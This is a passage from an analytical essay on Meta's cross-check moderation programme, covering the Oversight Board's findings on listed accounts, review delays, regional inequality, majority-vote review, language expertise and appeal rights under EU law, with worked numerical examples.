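Meta's cross-check programme is meant to prevent the removal of posts that break no rule. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, it began in 2013 and relied on lists of users, pages and groups. When a listed account posted something that seemed to break the rules, the post stayed up until more people had looked at it. Until September 2020, most employees could add entries to the lists. By October 2021, the lists had about 660,000 entries.

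The *Wall Street Journal* described the cross-check programme in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. Meta told the Board that the programme protected people such as journalists in conflict zones and members of marginalised communities who shared hate speech to condemn it. The lists also covered governments, politicians, celebrities, advertisers and other businesses. A business could qualify by spending enough on Meta's services or bringing in enough revenue. Meta also considered the seniority of the executives who would have to deal with the fallout from a mistake.

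Meta had a team to make sure that eligible government officials were on the lists, but no systematic way of finding journalists or human rights defenders. The Board couldn't check how many of them Meta had found. Almost five months after asking for the list, the Board received only limited information about each entry, without names.

In late 2021, Meta added a second route to cross-check review that didn't require being on a list. Software called the cross-check ranker scores posts that are about to be removed, based on the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance of a mistake, the expected audience and the type of account. Any user's post can qualify, but according to the Board's 2022 description, the two routes offered very different protection.

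| | Listed accounts | Posts chosen by the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | If reviewers have time |
| While waiting | Post stays up | Post stays up |
| If nobody gets to it | Post stays up indefinitely | First decision takes effect after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts found acceptable | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 70% to 80% |

The same regional teams handled both routes and had to review listed accounts first. If they had time for 100 more posts, and 30% of the posts from listed accounts were acceptable, reviewing those would prevent 30 wrongful removals, whereas reviewing posts chosen by the ranker would prevent about 70. The real difference would be smaller, since posts further down the ranker's queue are probably less likely to have been wrongly flagged. In some periods, listed accounts had the higher share of acceptable posts. But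 Meta told the Board that it wanted this share to be high, so it is odd that the route with the less reliable share was the one guaranteed review.

A high rate doesn't prove that the reviewers were right, because the rate also rises when a reviewer lets an advertiser's prohibited post stay up. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

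### One yes is enough

A post from a listed account could go through as many as five reviews, including the first, and the process ended as soon as one reviewer found the post acceptable. At least two reviewers had to agree with the original decision before Meta could remove the post. If two reviewers each misjudge 10% of posts, independently of each other, they will wrongly remove only 1% of the acceptable posts they see. But they will leave up 19% of the posts that break the rules, because either reviewer can clear a post by mistake.

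Meta preferred this imbalance, telling the Board that preventing wrongful removals was generally more important than limiting views of prohibited posts, "due to the perception of censorship".

The reviews were also slow. Meta's target for the regional teams was between 12 and 120 hours, but final decisions took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of this work. If they all took 12 days, the overall average would be five days even if every other decision were instant, so either the true average was well above five days or the figures cover different periods.

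A post stays up while it waits for review, so a delay burdens the people it harms rather than the account holder. The Board cites press reports that a famous footballer's accounts showed intimate images of another person without consent, and that users saw them 56 million times before Meta took them down. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It also told the Board that it had only removed the post, although the normal penalty was to disable the account.

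### Do mistakes about prominent accounts cost more?

Meta defends cross-check by arguing that wrongly removing content from a page with a large following affects all its followers, and that a mistake about a very large group can affect millions of people. This efficiency argument has some force. If two posts are equally likely to be acceptable, reviewing the one with a million readers does more good than reviewing the one with ten. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told the Board that a system like cross-check was valuable and arguably necessary, but wanted far more transparency.

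But a large audience doesn't justify leaving the post up in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that a post is acceptable, *V* the number of people who would see it while it waits, *c* the loss when one person misses an acceptable post, and *d* the harm when one person sees a prohibited one. Leaving it up is better if:

*pVc* > (1 − *p*)*Vd*

*V* appears on both sides, so it cancels, and the condition becomes *d*/*c* < *p*/(1 − *p*). The size of an account's following therefore doesn't affect whether a post should stay up during review, though a large following is a reason to review it sooner. If 90% of posts turn out to be acceptable, it makes sense to leave them up unless a view of a prohibited post does more than nine times as much harm as a missed view of an acceptable one. If only 30% do, the harm must be less than 0.43 times the loss for this to make sense. Possible spam could therefore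 often stay up during review, while possible intimate images should come down immediately.

The argument also depends on whose losses count. A call from an angry advertiser is a problem for Meta, but it isn't evidence that the public lost much. The people most able to reach an executive could probably get a mistake corrected without extra review, whereas an unknown activist might never manage it. This favours giving the activist the extra review, even if fewer people read their posts.

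The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) describes how Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, an American movement that opposes some of President Trump's policies, just before its planned nationwide protests. Meta apologised and said that an automated system had reacted to a spike in an account's "reading" behaviour. The Oversight Board said that the accounts should have been in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the mistake. Cases like this are the best argument for protecting selected accounts, because restoring an account after a protest does little to help organise it. Yet these accounts were not on Meta's lists, four years after the Board had warned that the company had no reliable way to find the people who belonged on them.

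### Unequal review and unequal rules

The Board's main objection was that cross-check treated users unequally. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts reviewed because of the lists. Per user, the two countries received about seven times as many of these reviews as the rest of the world, though the comparison is rough because the lists also covered Instagram. The Board linked the gap to revenue, since Meta's average revenue per person in the two countries was about 12 times as high as in Asia-Pacific.

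Efficiency could justify some of this gap if American posts had larger audiences or faced more mistaken removals. Unequal access to Meta's exceptions is harder to defend. Only specialist teams could apply some of them, including one for newsworthy posts. At the time, about 0.01% of the posts identified for action reached those teams through cross-check, but posts from listed accounts always reached them before Meta could take anything down. A journalist who wasn't on a list could lose a video of an attack even if a specialist would have called it newsworthy. She got less human attention than a listed politician and, in practice, faced stricter rules. Higher stakes may be a reason to review the politician's post first, but they don't explain why the journalist shouldn't be able to get an exception.

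The Board accepted that Meta could keep lists rather than give everyone an equal share of review, but wanted the lists to favour people whose posts matter for human rights, such as journalists and campaigners. It wanted these people to have a separate queue so that they wouldn't compete with business partners for reviewers. It also asked Meta to consider reserving some of the specialists' time for posts chosen by the ranker, which resembles the guaranteed minimum in the simulations of calls to mothers.

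Of the Board's 32 recommendations, Meta accepted 11 fully and 15 in part, declined five and said it was still assessing one. It agreed to clear the backlog and to separate business and human rights lists where possible. It also said it already removed some extremely severe posts before the extra review. On reserving specialists' time, it promised only to explore letting more reviewers apply the exceptions, as long as quality didn't suffer.

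Meta refused to let users apply for a place on the lists or to mark listed accounts publicly, because people might exploit the system or target those accounts. That concern is serious for a dissident but less convincing for government ministers and large advertisers, and the Board had asked for public labels only on groups such as officials, candidates, media organisations and business partners. Meta also refused to publish how many views prohibited posts received while review was pending, saying that it already reported how common prohibited content was overall. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can weigh the harm from the delays against the mistakes that cross-check prevents.

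Users can now ask to be left off the lists, but Meta won't tell them whether they are on one.

### From lists to majority votes

In March 2025, Meta's cross-check team asked the Oversight Board how to extend the programme's protection to more users, according to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). Meta then invested further in another system, Dynamic Multi Review, while its specialists continued to review the most sensitive posts, such as those about activism and journalism.

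Dynamic Multi Review sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority. With three reviewers who each misjudge 10% of posts independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, whether the post is acceptable or not. Compared with the two-reviewer rule for listed accounts, this wrongly removes more acceptable posts but leaves up far fewer prohibited ones. The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, so the average post takes about 2.2 reviews. In practice, reviewers may make the same mistakes, especially if they all rely on the same poor translation, and then a vote helps much less.

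Meta also said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. Better software could remove fewer harmless posts, but the public has little evidence to check whether it does. The Board's statement on No Kings in October 2026, covered in IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, also criticised Meta's action against advertising accounts linked to President Lula during Brazil's election campaign. The Board said those cases should have gone to specialist reviewers and that Meta still published no adequate measure of how well its enforcement worked.

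### Can the reviewer read the post?

A second look is less useful if the reviewer doesn't understand the post's language. Cross-check's regional teams included people who knew the local language, but in 2022 the specialists who could apply every exception had no language or regional expertise and relied on the teams' translations. Meta also told the Board that non-native speakers reviewed some languages using translation software and a tool that highlights slurs. The highlighting tool could easily flag a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, and miss a politely worded threat.

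Meta agreed to use reviewers who speak the language of the content wherever possible, but warned that waiting for one could delay a decision. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes about five people working 35 hours a week each, so if only a few people can review content in a language, they can't cover every hour of the week.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each of the EU's official languages. These figures are useful, but a language with more moderators per user can still have too few on duty. A platform might have 200 moderators for a language with 40 million users and ten for a language with one million. The smaller language has twice as many moderators per user, but only about two of them are on duty at any time. If both are busy when a violent video starts to spread, nobody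 else can review it.

Dividing by decisions instead of users can also mislead. If the software misses most of the harmful posts in the smaller language, its moderators receive few cases and appear to have plenty of time, so a low workload could be a sign of neglect. The counts also don't show how well moderators know a language, whether the platform counts bilingual moderators twice, or how much time they spend on each language. The requirement doesn't cover languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Arabic and Turkish, even though many people in Europe use them. A better test would have native speakers recheck a random sample of decisions in each language, including decisions to leave posts up.

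### A right to ask for a person

Companies use ranking to direct human attention to the posts where they expect it to matter most, while a legal right makes it available to anyone who asks. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain free of charge about decisions on their posts and accounts. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

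The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, goes further in some cases. As adopted in 2016, it restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Losing an account that provides someone's income might count as a significant effect, though losing one holiday photo probably would not.

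Neither law guarantees much of a reviewer's time. Suppose users complained about 1% of the 100 million actions Meta was attempting each day in 2022. At two minutes each, those million complaints would take about 33,000 hours to review, which would require more than 4,000 people working eight hours every day. A company with fewer reviewers could have them supervise software that handles most of the complaints, or have them spend only a few seconds on each complaint. Either approach might satisfy the wording of the Digital Services Act but give users little of what they wanted.

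The right also helps only people who use it. As with support on request in the smoking programme, the people who ask may not be the ones who most need help. A user has to notice the decision, understand the notice, believe a complaint is worth making and explain what went wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, with the same number of mistakes, but users of the second language are a quarter as likely to appeal.

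| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 1,300 | 325 |
| Appeals that succeed | 400 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 31% | 31% |
| Wrongful removals that remain | 600 | 900 |

The success rates are identical, so a report that gave only those rates would suggest that the platform treated both groups equally. A high success rate can also mean either that the platform makes many mistakes or that only people with strong cases appeal.

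Meta's figures on another remedy have the same gap. Users can remove a first, less serious penalty from their account by completing a short course on the rules. Turner reports that more than 7.1 million Facebook users were eligible over three months in early 2025, and that 80% of those who started the course finished it and had their restrictions lifted. These figures leave out how many eligible users started the course. If one in ten did, it would have helped 8% of eligible users.

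The Board's consultation on cross-check was open to the public but didn't attract a balanced range of users. Of the 87 comments, 55 came from the United States and Canada and two from Central and South Asia. This is only weak evidence that people use appeals unequally, because commenting on a policy is different from appealing against a decision, and the story began in an American newspaper.

In mid-2022, about a third of the content in Meta's cross-check program couldn't be appealed to the Oversight Board, and Meta agreed to close that gap. Account bans remained a problem. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handled them.

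Random checks of unappealed removals would show how many mistakes appeals miss. In the example, native speakers would find mistakes in about 7% of these removals in the first language and 9% in the second. The platform could then move some reviewers to the second language or make its appeals process easier to use in that language.
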